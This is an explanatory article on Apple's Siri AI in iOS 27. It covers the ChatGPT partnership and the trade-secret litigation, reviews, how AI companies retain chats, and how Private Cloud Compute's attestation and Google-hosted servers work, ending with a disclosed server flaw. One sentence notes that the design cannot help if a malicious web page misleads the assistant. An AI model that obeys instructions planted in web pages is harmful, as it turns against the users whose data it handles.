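Apple had already tried building another company's chatbot, ChatGPT, into its devices. In June 2024 it announced that Siri would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT, and the feature arrived that December. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple needed up-to-date AI for an ageing Siri, while OpenAI needed a very large partner to keep up its momentum. According to TechRepublic's *Apple and OpenAI's ChatGPT Deal Reportedly Risks Legal Clash*, people could see ChatGPT's answers inside Siri and send it photos through Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for asking about what the camera sees.

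OpenAI was unhappy with the results of its Apple deal well before WWDC. OpenAI had believed the deal could bring in billions of dollars a year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership*. In May, MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026) reported OpenAI's complaints that people had to say or type "ChatGPT" to get an answer from it, and that the answers contained less information than those in ChatGPT's own app. An OpenAI executive said that Apple hadn't "even made an honest effort". Attempts to renegotiate had stalled, and OpenAI's lawyers were considering a letter accusing Apple of breach of contract.

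The Next Web also reported that users overwhelmingly preferred the separate ChatGPT app. This is a little awkward for Federighi, because these people could have used the chatbot built into their phones. But the built-in version was plainly the worse product. It gave shorter answers and couldn't search the user's messages as Siri AI can. The episode suggests that building a chatbot into a phone achieves little if the chatbot can't use anything extra on the phone, such as the user's messages.

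ChatGPT is still available in iOS 27 but is less visible than before. The Siri app uses Siri AI by default, and Mendes found that users can switch to ChatGPT by pressing and holding the text box, tapping "Ask…", and choosing it from a list of two options. No speaker mentioned this in the keynote.

Many people had expected Siri to offer other chatbots alongside ChatGPT. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, asked what had happened to Siri Extensions, a rumoured feature that would have added them. Techlicious tested a beta version in July and found only ChatGPT in the settings, though it wrote that Apple had said people would be able to choose Claude, Gemini or Grok. Apple made no such promise in the keynote or in its press release about Siri AI, so the reviewer may have mistaken the rumour for an announcement.

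The rumour had some basis. On the day iOS 27 came out, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that someone using the name "pdfu" had found a hidden mechanism in Apple's software, called Model Delegation, that allows Claude to appear as a Siri extension in the same way as ChatGPT. Apple has evidently prepared for this, but it may never switch the feature on, since companies do leave unused code in their products. If it does, Siri could handle tasks that involve the phone and leave hard questions to a stronger model.

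### Apple and OpenAI in court

OpenAI had threatened to sue, but Apple sued first, over hardware trade secrets. According to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*, Apple filed the suit on 10 July against OpenAI, its hardware start-up io Products and two former Apple employees, accusing them of a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. The suit makes four claims under federal trade-secret law and two for breach of contract, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). The allegations involve components such as batteries and main circuit boards. Apple says that its ChatGPT agreement with OpenAI is separate and that the suit doesn't challenge it.

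Apple did well early in the case. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant it an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect full copies of the data on 14 employees' devices. Such an agreement isn't an admission that anyone stole anything.

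OpenAI then made a very similar accusation, telling the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given them to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and may bring counterclaims. The trial is set for July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026), so ChatGPT could remain an option in Siri for many months during the case.

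None of this shows whether Siri AI is any good. But OpenAI's interest in making devices suggests that the company partly agrees with Federighi. An app on another company's phone can do only what the phone's maker allows, and OpenAI has worked within Apple's limits for two years.

### Release, languages and devices

Siri AI came out alongside iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to Apple's online list of announcements. As announced in June, it was an English-only beta. At an event the week before the release, Apple had promised five more languages in October, 9to5Mac reported. This time it kept to its schedule, adding French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October with the 27.2 updates. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) confirms that speakers of those languages can use it to find personal information and carry out multi-step tasks.

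Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Adds Languages*, quotes Apple's plan to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. Siri AI would then support ten of the 16 languages in which Apple offers its other AI features. The other six are Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and simplified Chinese. Most people who use those languages live in the European Union or China, where Siri AI isn't available on iPhones, so Apple has little reason to hurry.

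Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max, and every model from the iPhone 16 onwards. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the newest iPad mini, the MacBook Neo, the Vision Pro headset, and recent Apple Watches with a suitable iPhone nearby. The more expressive voices and more accurate dictation require Apple's larger on-device model, which, among phones from before this autumn, runs only on the iPhone Air and the two iPhone 17 Pro models. iOS 27 works on phones as old as the iPhone 11, so many people who installed it got the new design and faster apps but not the new Siri.

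Every phone covered by the false-advertising settlement can run Siri AI. People who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 for the personal Siri therefore got it almost exactly two years later, if they still had the phone.

### What reviewers found

Early reviews of the unfinished software varied. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* describes a week with the first beta in June. The reviewer, who tests phones for a living and was used to Gemini and ChatGPT, thought Siri AI seemed to offer real understanding but had a long way to go before it was polished enough for most people. In July, Techlicious found it "clearly" better than the old Siri, but slightly slower to respond and limited in what it remembered.

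Viticci wasn't impressed at first. In a July column for MacStories, after about a month with the beta, he still saw many flaws but had decided he was judging it by the wrong standard. He argued that Apple starts with what ordinary people need and adds power later, so people who already give an AI hours of complicated work are bound to find the first version limited.

After the release, the technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests with Siri AI. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reported that Pogue was impressed. Christoffel found the list useful because years of disappointment had taught him to ask Siri for only a few things, such as timers, reminders and music. Habits like this could be a real problem for Apple, because Siri's users have had nearly 15 years to learn what not to ask, whereas ChatGPT's users had no such habits when they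 started.

TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* compared the two more directly, testing Siri AI on five tasks its writer normally gave to ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of the chatbot. Siri AI did better than the writer had expected and began to change how the writer used AI.

In each of these tests, one person chose the requests and judged the answers, so none of them shows how often Siri AI fails for everyone else. Although 125 requests is a lot for one reviewer, a feature that fails one time in 50 could still look nearly perfect in a test of that size, even though it would fail constantly across the millions of people who use their phones every day.

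In his September review, Viticci credited Siri AI with three advantages that he thought no other company could match: it is built into the device, it has the user's personal context, and it can work with the apps already installed. He called it "a breath of fresh air". But he found its models "subpar" and couldn't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. He also wondered whether Siri AI was passable only because it had "an unfair advantage" from connections that other companies' models can't use.

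Many iPhone owners will use both. iThinkDifferent's *Is Siri AI better than ChatGPT?* recommends Siri AI for personal information and tasks on the device, and ChatGPT for research, writing and solving problems. That division seems about right for now. Titi could have planned his party this way, using ChatGPT to write the menu and Siri AI to find the cookies.

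## Privacy by default: what AI companies keep

Siri AI had to search Justin Titi's private messages to find Maria's cookies. Anyone who lets an assistant do that will want to know whether the company keeps the question and the answer. Just before handing over to Rockwell, Federighi said that many AI providers talk about privacy, but "by default, most of them retain your personal ...", according to Apple's transcript. He said this leaves "the onus on you to defend your privacy", for example by using temporary chats, deleting conversations, or turning off entire features.

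He was right about the best-known rivals. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI all keep conversations unless the user takes action. But the Siri app keeps them too, and the main difference is who can read them. Some of Apple's other defaults also closely fit his description.

### What can happen to a conversation

When someone asks a chatbot about a rash, the company can keep the conversation so that the person can reread it later. It can also use the text to train its next model, show it to an employee or contractor who checks the quality of the answers, hand it to a court, or use it to choose advertisements.

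Federighi's claim was only about storing chats. A company can store them for years without training on them, as OpenAI does by default for its business customers. Storage still matters for privacy because a company can't hand over chats it has deleted.

Nolan quoted the claim without the three examples, which makes it sound harsher than it was. Federighi conceded by listing them that users of rival products can protect themselves. He complained that they have to find the right setting first, and many never look.

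### ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI

These rules applied to ordinary consumer accounts at the end of 2025. The companies revise them often, so some details may have changed by the June 2026 keynote.

| Service | How long it keeps chats by default | Training by default | Temporary chats | After the user deletes a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Yes, with a setting to refuse | Not used for training; OpenAI deletes them within 30 days | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons |
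| Gemini | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | Not used for training; Google keeps them for up to 72 hours | Usually gone in about two months, but chats that staff have reviewed stay for up to three years |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them | The user chooses, but the switch starts in the "on" position | Not used for training; Anthropic normally keeps them for 30 days | Normally gone within 30 days; chats flagged for misuse can stay for two years |
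| Meta AI | Until the user deletes them | Yes; people in Europe can object | None in the app that Meta launched in April 2025 | Up to 90 days, and up to 90 more for backups |

All four kept chats by default, so "most" was, if anything, an understatement. Only Google set an expiry date. Shortly before the keynote, EMARKETER's *Siri's privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* listed the same choice of 3, 18 or 36 months, but described automatic deletion as opt-in.

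Anthropic had recently moved closer to Federighi's description. Until August 2025, it did not normally train its models on consumers' chats. It then asked users whether to allow this, in a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch already turned on. Anyone who pressed the button without noticing the switch agreed to training. Anthropic can keep their chats in its training data for up to five years, with identifying details removed.

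Deleting a chat doesn't always remove every copy. Google keeps the chats its reviewers read, unlinked from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. It advises people not to type anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but that is hard to follow for someone asking about a medical symptom. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep temporary chats for about a month to check for misuse.

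The companies differ most over advertising. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people tell Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, so someone who chats about hiking may start to see ads for boots. Users could not opt out, but Meta initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It matches them partly to the subject of the conversation, but says advertisers never see the chats. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude ad-free.

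Federighi's "most of them" is accurate about defaults, but it covers all of these companies equally, so it isn't much use for deciding whom to trust. A person who minds advertising has far more reason to avoid Meta AI than Claude.

### The court order against OpenAI

In 2025 a court in New York overrode the settings ChatGPT's users had chosen. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and worried that OpenAI was deleting chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output it would otherwise have deleted.

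The order applied to temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose contracts ruled out any storage. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand in June.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the publishers that Wang approved in October. The company went back to deleting chats within 30 days. It still had to keep some of the chats it had saved between April and September, in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

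A person who used a temporary chat that June to ask about a divorce had done what a privacy guide would recommend, but OpenAI could still have had the conversation months later. Nobody published it, and the publishers' lawyers were not free to browse the stored chats. But the user was not a party to the case and had no say in whether the conversation was kept.

The publishers eventually got some chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that nearly all of the conversations were unrelated to the case.

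Federighi didn't mention any of this, though it supports his argument better than anything he said. He complained that users have to protect themselves, and these users had taken two of the three steps he listed without getting the protection they expected. The customers not covered by the order were mostly companies that had negotiated better terms.

### The older Siri and its recordings

Apple itself stored transcripts of Siri requests by default on the day of the keynote, according to *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a company notice dated 11 February 2026 and still on its website in early July. Apple could use the transcripts to fine-tune its models and have people review some of them. It could keep transcripts for up to two years, and reviewed ones for longer.

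Apple stored the audio only if the user agreed. But the only way its notice offered to refuse the storage of transcripts was to turn Siri off, although users could delete the copies on their own devices. Federighi gave three examples of what other companies' customers have to do, and the last was turning off an entire feature.

Apple addresses part of this well by filing the transcripts under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's Apple account. An employee couldn't easily look up what a particular person had asked Siri, whereas OpenAI stores each person's chats under that person's account. But the words in a transcript can still identify someone. For example, a request to text a named person that you are running late at a named clinic could identify you without an account number.

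These rules go back to a scandal in 2019. That July, The Guardian reported that contractors who graded Siri's answers regularly heard private moments, including medical appointments and couples having sex. In many cases Siri had started recording by accident. Apple suspended the grading and apologized. Apple World Today's *Apple issues statement about Siri’s privacy protections* reports that the company decided it would no longer keep audio unless people gave permission, but would keep using the computer-generated transcripts.

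A lawsuit followed the same year. According to 9to5Mac, the plaintiffs alleged that Apple had recorded conversations without consent and shared them with third parties, which led to targeted advertisements. Apple denied this but agreed to pay $95 million, The Mac Observer reported in *Here’s Apple’s Official Statement on Siri; Apple Siri Settlement*. Owners could claim up to $20 per affected device, for at most five devices. The $250 million settlement over the missing Siri features was a separate case.

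The plaintiffs were right that contractors listened to recordings, and Apple changed its practice because of it. Their other main complaint, about advertisements, has weaker support. It rests on people who mentioned a product aloud and then saw it advertised, which also happens by coincidence, and no court ruled on it. A spokesperson told Tom's Guide, in *Apple responds to Siri lawsuit*, that Apple had settled to move on from concerns about grading that it "already addressed in 2019". The company also said that it had never sold Siri data or used it for marketing profiles.

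According to The Mac Observer's summary of Apple's position, Siri interactions "are not retained by default", but that was true only of the audio. This distinction is easy to miss and would probably have surprised Federighi's audience in June.

### What happens to a Siri AI conversation

Apple went further with Siri AI, promising that Private Cloud Compute would keep none of the requests sent to it. In its privacy notice of 14 September 2026, the day of the release, Apple says it may record the approximate size of the request and response, which features the person used and how long the work took. It does not record the content. Users can also switch on a report of the requests their device sends to the servers.

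The Siri app saves each conversation and syncs it through iCloud, along with any pictures the user took to ask about. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* found that the test version kept conversations "Forever" unless the user chose 30 days or one year. The setting, called "Keep Conversations", is under Siri in the Settings app. The writer was unsettled to find a dated list of her late-night questions and half-finished thoughts, because the old Siri had never shown her anything like it.

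Apple's plans had sounded stricter before the keynote. MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple would begin its privacy pitch with an option to delete chats automatically. Apple did provide the option but left it off by default, so Siri AI users who want old conversations deleted have to change a setting.

Federighi told reporters after the keynote that requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). If he meant requests to Apple's AI servers, his statement matches what Apple promises. It is wrong about Siri AI as a whole, because he had just announced a feature for storing conversations.

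He would say that this is the user's own copy. That defence depends on encryption. Apple encrypts some iCloud data end to end, so only the user's devices have the keys and Apple can't read it, even under a court order. For other data, Apple holds the keys, so it can help a customer who has forgotten a password, but it can also unlock the data for the police.

techyes (2026), a technology site, reported after the keynote that Siri conversations would stay on the device and in the user's "end-to-end encrypted iCloud account". That is probably right, and it would fit the way Apple treats messages and health records. But Apple's own wording was vaguer. In the keynote and the press release it said only that iCloud syncs the history "privately".

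Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, as it stood in July, did not make clear whether conversations in the Siri app are encrypted end to end. Apple lists "Siri information" among the data that it always encrypts this way, but defines the term as Siri's settings, its personalization and a small sample of requests. It doesn't list the conversations. The page may have been out of date, since Siri AI was still in testing.

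iCloud backups could also give Apple a way to read Siri conversations. Apple encrypts synced messages end to end, but by default it holds the keys to users' iCloud backups, which include a key to those messages. Apple therefore has the means to read the messages of anyone who uses the default backup settings. Users can prevent this by turning on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that also encrypts backups end to end. If Apple treats Siri conversations the same way, users would have to turn on this setting to protect them too.

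#### Training on what people say to Siri

Apple asks people before using their conversations for training. Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*, describes a screen that appears when someone turns on Siri AI, with the options "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". Apple had asked a similar question for years and collects the same kinds of data as before, but it can now use them to train the Apple Foundation Models as well as Siri and dictation.

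AppleInsider's Amber Neely saw this as a reversal, because Apple had assured customers that it didn't need their data to make its AI work. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes her pointing out that Apple mentions "review personnel" without saying whether they are its own employees.

Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, a notice of 26 October about the older version of the programme, gives a partial answer. It says only Apple employees may listen to the audio, but doesn't specify who reads the text. Reviewers may also see the names of a user's contacts or apps if they need them to judge a response. Apple can keep what it collects for up to two years, and the reviewed part for longer.

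Apple treats its users better than its rivals do on training. It shares nothing until the user agrees, while OpenAI and Google opt users in by default and let them opt out. Apple's wording for the refusal, "Not Now", is slightly pushy, but choosing it still declines sharing.

#### Searches and switches

Apple's privacy protections are weaker for web searches. According to its notice about search, Apple stores people's search queries by default to improve its search service. People can prevent this by turning off a setting called "Help Apple Improve Search". Siri AI uses the same service to answer questions about current events, so Apple may keep a search query generated from a question even if its AI servers don't keep the question itself. It is hard to tell from Apple's notices how often this happens, or how much of the original question such a query contains.

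The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, had complained about this kind of vagueness before, when it looked into Gemini and the earlier Apple Intelligence and couldn't always find out how the companies stored data or who had access to it. Four days after Siri AI came out, the group published instructions for restricting it. In *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) grants that the new Siri is far more powerful, but says this comes "at the cost of deeper access". Apple has merged Siri with Spotlight, so a person who only wants to look up an app or a phone number now finds Siri there too.

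iPhone owners have also lost a simple way out. Tsai quotes a commenter, nunez, who noticed that iOS 26 had a single switch for turning off all of Apple Intelligence. In iOS 27, people have to turn off each feature separately. Apple may have had technical reasons, now that the AI runs through so much of the system, but it is an odd change from a company that had just complained about leaving the work to users.

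### Browsers that "track your every move"

Beth Dakin made a similar accusation about web browsers. She said Safari keeps people in control of their browsing data by sharing it with nobody, "not even Apple", unlike "some browsers with AI" that follow everything you do. She didn't name those browsers, but the most likely candidates are Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both released in 2025. Google and Microsoft have also added AI to Chrome and Edge.

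Comments by Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on a podcast in April 2025 strongly supported her argument. He said that one reason for building a browser was to collect data from outside the company's own app, so that it could understand its users better and show them more relevant ads. He expected people to accept this in return for better ads, and the company later said that they could opt out of the personalization.

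OpenAI's stated policy is more restrained. An optional Atlas feature called browser memories lets ChatGPT remember useful details from the pages a person visits. Users can switch it off, hide particular websites from ChatGPT or browse in a private window, and OpenAI doesn't train on the pages they visit unless they allow it. But when Lena Cohen of the EFF tried Atlas for The Washington Post that October, it remembered a doctor's name and that she had looked up reproductive health services, although OpenAI had said it designed the feature not to store such things.

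In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Yash Vekaria and colleagues recorded what ten popular AI assistants, installed as browser extensions, sent over the internet. Several sent the full contents of a page to their makers' servers, and one, Merlin, also sent what the user had typed into forms. The researchers tested the assistants on both public pages and private ones, such as a health portal, and some kept collecting data on the private pages. The findings only partly support Dakin because the study covered extensions rather than whole browsers.

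The phrase "every move" overstates how much Atlas tracks when its memories are turned off, but may understate how much Merlin does. Any assistant that runs on a company's servers has to send a page there to summarize it. This becomes tracking when the company keeps a record of the pages or collects them when the user hasn't asked for help.

Dakin's claim about Safari itself holds up fairly well. Apple says it encrypts browsing history and open tabs end to end in iCloud. Bookmarks don't get this protection by default, so Apple could read them if it had to. Most people who search in Safari send their queries straight to Google, which can see them despite this encryption. Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine.

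### Why users and companies might want chats kept

Many people like having their chats kept. Cult of Mac's *Apple’s AI-powered Siri may forget your chats by design* pointed out before the keynote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rely on past conversations and saved memories to give more accurate answers. Someone who has told a chatbot about a nut allergy doesn't want to repeat it with every recipe request. The Next Web called Apple's privacy design both its "competitive differentiator" and "its excuse", because it is harder for an assistant to help when it remembers less.

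Apple evidently agrees that people want their old conversations, or it wouldn't have built the Siri app. It stores them so that only the user can open them, assuming the encryption is what it appears to be. The phone therefore has to send any relevant history to the server again with each new request, and someone who loses every device and recovery key loses the conversations as well. But the design shows that a company can let people continue old conversations without being able to read everything they have typed.

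Misuse is harder to deal with when a company keeps no record of users' requests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and then blackmail them. A request for help with one small program may look ordinary, and it can take a series of requests to reveal an attack. A company without records can refuse a dangerous request when it arrives, but it can't go back a week later to see what else the same person was doing.

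Apple can probably accept that, because Siri AI is a poor tool for a hacker compared with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic can't accept it as easily, so it would be unfair to treat all of their record-keeping as carelessness about privacy. But both companies normally take about a month to check temporary chats, so catching criminals doesn't explain why they keep everyone else's conversations for years. They keep them partly so users can reread them and partly, unless the user objects, to train better models. Apple's setup screen shows that a company can simply ask users about the training.

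## Private Cloud Compute and the claim that outsiders can check it

Federighi told the keynote audience that Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests on Apple's servers, neither stores users' data nor makes it accessible to Apple. He added that "outside experts can continue to verify this promise at any time", according to Apple's transcript. Without such checks, people would have to take Apple's word for it, and the promise would be worth much less.

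Apple's claim that outsiders can check Private Cloud Compute is mostly true for the servers it builds itself. Researchers can download the software and look for security flaws, and Apple has paid one of them $150,000 for finding one. Outside experts still had very little to check on the servers in Google's data centres, which Apple announced on the day of the keynote. The design also protects people only from whoever runs the servers, so it can't help if a malicious web page misleads the assistant.

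### How a photo edit reaches a server and comes back

Alok Deshpande's photo demonstration is a useful example because it ran partly on the phone and partly on a server. He had taken a picture of his children on their last day of school and wished he had framed it better. A new tool called Spatial Reframing let him drag the photo to shift the perspective, as if he had moved the camera.

While Deshpande dragged to change the photo's viewpoint, the phone generated a live preview on its own. The preview was blurred around the edges, where the new viewpoint included things the camera hadn't captured. Filling those gaps convincingly takes a large image model, which Apple runs on its servers, so the phone had to send the photo there when he tapped "Reframe".

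Siri AI uses the same servers. When Titi planned his party, the phone could find Maria's message about cookies by itself, but a server model presumably wrote the menu, so the phone had to send the text about the cookies with the request.

Apple can't keep these requests unreadable to its servers, as it does with iMessages in transit. A server can't extend a picture it can't see. There is a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, known as homomorphic encryption, but it is still far too slow for large AI models. So a computer in a data centre has to hold the unencrypted photo for a moment. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description from 2024, the company explains how it tries to make sure that no other computer, and no person, ever sees it. For Deshpande's photo, the steps would go like this:

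1. The phone prepares a request containing the photo, the instructions and the name of the model it needs. It adds a single-use token, which shows that the request is legitimate but not whose it is.
2. The request goes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
3. Apple's load balancer, the machine that shares out the work, suggests a small group of servers that are likely to be free. It has no information about who is asking.
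4. The phone checks what software each of those servers is running, and encrypts the request so that only the ones that pass can open it.
5. One of the servers decrypts the photo, fills in the missing edges and sends back the result.
6. The server deletes the photo and everything else that came with it.

The check in step 4 is called attestation. As a server starts up, its security chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if even one character of the program changes. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that nobody can copy from the chip. Apple lists the fingerprints of all its releases in a public log and can't remove an entry without leaving evidence. The phone compares the server's fingerprint with the log and sends nothing if it finds no match.

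Each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, which limits the damage if an attacker takes one over. Suppose, for illustration, that Apple had 10,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 50 of them. An attacker who controlled one server could open about one request in 200, and couldn't choose whose. To use a particular person's internet address to steer their requests to that server, the attacker would also have to break into the relay and the load balancer.

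Apple also built these servers without most of the tools engineers normally use to inspect a machine. Nobody can log in remotely, even to fix a breakdown, and the only records that can leave the server are a limited set of measurements Apple has approved in advance. If a piece of the photo ended up in the server's storage, it would become unreadable at the next restart, when the server discards the storage's encryption key and makes a new one.

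This would have mattered in a case like the one against OpenAI. A court can't order a company to preserve chats that no longer exist, but it could order the company to start keeping new ones. Apple would then have to release new software that stored requests, and that release would have to appear in the public log before any iPhone sent data to it. OpenAI's users had no comparable way to see such a change.

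### The move into Google's data centres

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple-designed chips. On 8 June, in a post called *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia AI chips. Apple's audit report for the year to April 2026 shows that it already kept some of its own servers in other companies' buildings, but this was the first time that customers' requests would run on another company's machines under the Private Cloud Compute name.

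Most requests still don't go to Google's servers. Only AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model for the hardest requests, runs there. Apple says its everyday server model and image model run on its own chips, so Deshpande's photo would have stayed on Apple's hardware. Titi's comparison of three quotes for a shed might have been hard enough to go to Google, though Apple didn't say so. InfoQ (2026) described the change as an expansion of Apple's system rather than a migration, and noted that the companies hadn't disclosed which Google regions were involved or how much capacity Apple had bought.

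Normally, whoever runs a data centre can read the memory of any program running there. The new servers use confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) so that the rest of the server can read only scrambled data. Intel provides this for the main processor and Nvidia for the AI chips. Google adds its own Titan chip, which checks that the server has started up correctly, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain from Google's side in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

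Apple says it doesn't depend on confidential computing alone, which is wise. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated confidential computing on Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine. Chipmakers generally say the feature was never meant to stop such attacks, but a data centre's owner has physical access to every machine in it.

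Apple therefore added several protections of its own. It keeps a permanent, checkable record of every piece of Google hardware in the system, so that nobody can add a tampered server unnoticed. Where a compromised part could leak user data, Apple requires security hardware from at least two independent companies to prove that the software is genuine. The keys are kept in a separate virtual machine that accepts no outside input. Apple also requires that it be able to inspect the software underneath the virtual machines, which a cloud company would usually control. Google worked with Apple on an open-source version for this purpose.

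Google owns the machines, but Apple decides what software runs on them. Sebastien Marineau-Mes told reporters that "Apple devices are only allowed to talk to software that's been signed by Apple" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*). If Google changed the software without Apple's approval, iPhones should stop sending requests to those machines.

Apple says its requirements for the system have not changed, but its customers now have to trust more companies. On Apple's own servers, they rely on Apple to have made the chips properly. On the new servers, they also rely on Intel, Nvidia and Google. This could make a deliberately planted weakness harder to exploit, because an attacker may have to defeat two companies' hardware at once. However, a system with more parts from more suppliers also has more places for ordinary mistakes.

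Apple wrote that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, while the software was in testing, but it didn't list which protections were missing. Some people who tried Siri AI in June may have sent their hardest requests to servers that didn't yet meet Apple's full standard.

Later that month Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, set out a scale for judging cloud AI at a conference in San Francisco. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), a level 0 service protects privacy mainly through company policy. Level 1 adds sealed servers that auditors can examine. At level 2, outsiders can verify the software and the operator can't single out a user. Level 3 adds defences against doctored hardware and against attackers who deduce secrets from a chip's behaviour.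 The scale is useful, though its top level closely resembles what Apple had just built.

### Federighi's answer about Google's models

Reporters asked about Google at the press event after the keynote. Welch quotes Federighi's reply: "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." Federighi added that questions about current events would pass through Apple's own system.

His statement about the models is probably true, and it fits what Apple has published about making its own with Gemini technology. But it does little to address the worry about privacy. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and no data goes back to the company that trained it unless somebody builds software to send it. Google would learn nothing if Apple ran an unmodified Gemini model on a sealed server, but a company renting Apple an ordinary server might be able to read everything, even if Apple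 had made the model entirely by itself.

Privacy depends on who can see into the machine while it works, and Marineau-Mes addressed that better than Federighi did. Federighi's reply is more useful as a point about the product.

### What researchers can inspect, and what they have to trust

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the design soon after Apple announced it in June 2024, working only from Apple's description. Its *PCC* (2024) called the design excellent in conventional security terms, but warned that outsiders could check only what Apple chose to release, and that Apple was "notoriously secretive".

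Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, published that October, introduced tools that let anyone with a recent enough Mac run a copy of the server software, send it test requests, and change it to see what breaks. Researchers can also check the public log and download the program files behind each entry. Apple also published the source code for some important parts, including the attestation code and the filter that controls which records can leave a server.

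Apple also extended its bug bounty, the programme through which it pays people who report security flaws, to cover these servers.

| What the researcher has to demonstrate | Maximum payment, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs any code on a server, with any level of privilege | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that reaches a user's request, or sensitive details about it, outside the protected area | $250,000 |
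| The same kind of access, by someone with a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| A way to run code that attestation hasn't covered | $100,000 |
| An accidental leak caused by a mistake in setting up the system | $50,000 |

These amounts may be out of date, because by September 2026 Apple was making big changes to the bounty programme (Waichulis, 2026, *Security Bite Podcast*).

Even so, a researcher with a Mac has to take several things on trust. Attestation depends on the security chip reporting accurately, and people outside Apple can't easily take apart a server chip that Apple doesn't sell. Apple says it photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, that several of its teams check the server again when it arrives, and that an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Researchers also have to trust the phone, because Apple writes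 the software that compares the fingerprints. Where Apple hasn't published the source code, researchers have to work backwards from the finished program, which is slow.

"At any time" was also a slight overstatement. Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish the software after a release enters the log, so a server can handle people's requests for weeks before outsiders can study what it runs. The log does ensure that they will eventually find out, and that Apple can't show them a different version.

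Apple also commissions an outside audit and publishes a new report every quarter. Apple says the audit covers how it prepares and protects the servers, and that the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services. The audit is therefore different from the verification that Federighi had in mind. One of the reports covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended more than a month before Apple announced the Google servers.

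Outside experts could not yet check those servers on 8 June. Apple said it would publish all the software, provide research tools and give researchers access to live machines through the bounty programme. InfoQ reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. Federighi told his audience that experts could "continue" to verify the privacy promise, but this was true only for the older part of the system.

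### The flaw that earned $150,000

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, tested Apple's promise with Apple's own research tools and found a weakness in the program that prepares a server as it starts up. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program didn't properly check where it put the files it unpacked. An attacker who could give it a doctored package could plant files on the server with full administrator rights. One of the checks that might have caught this was an empty function in Apple's published source code.

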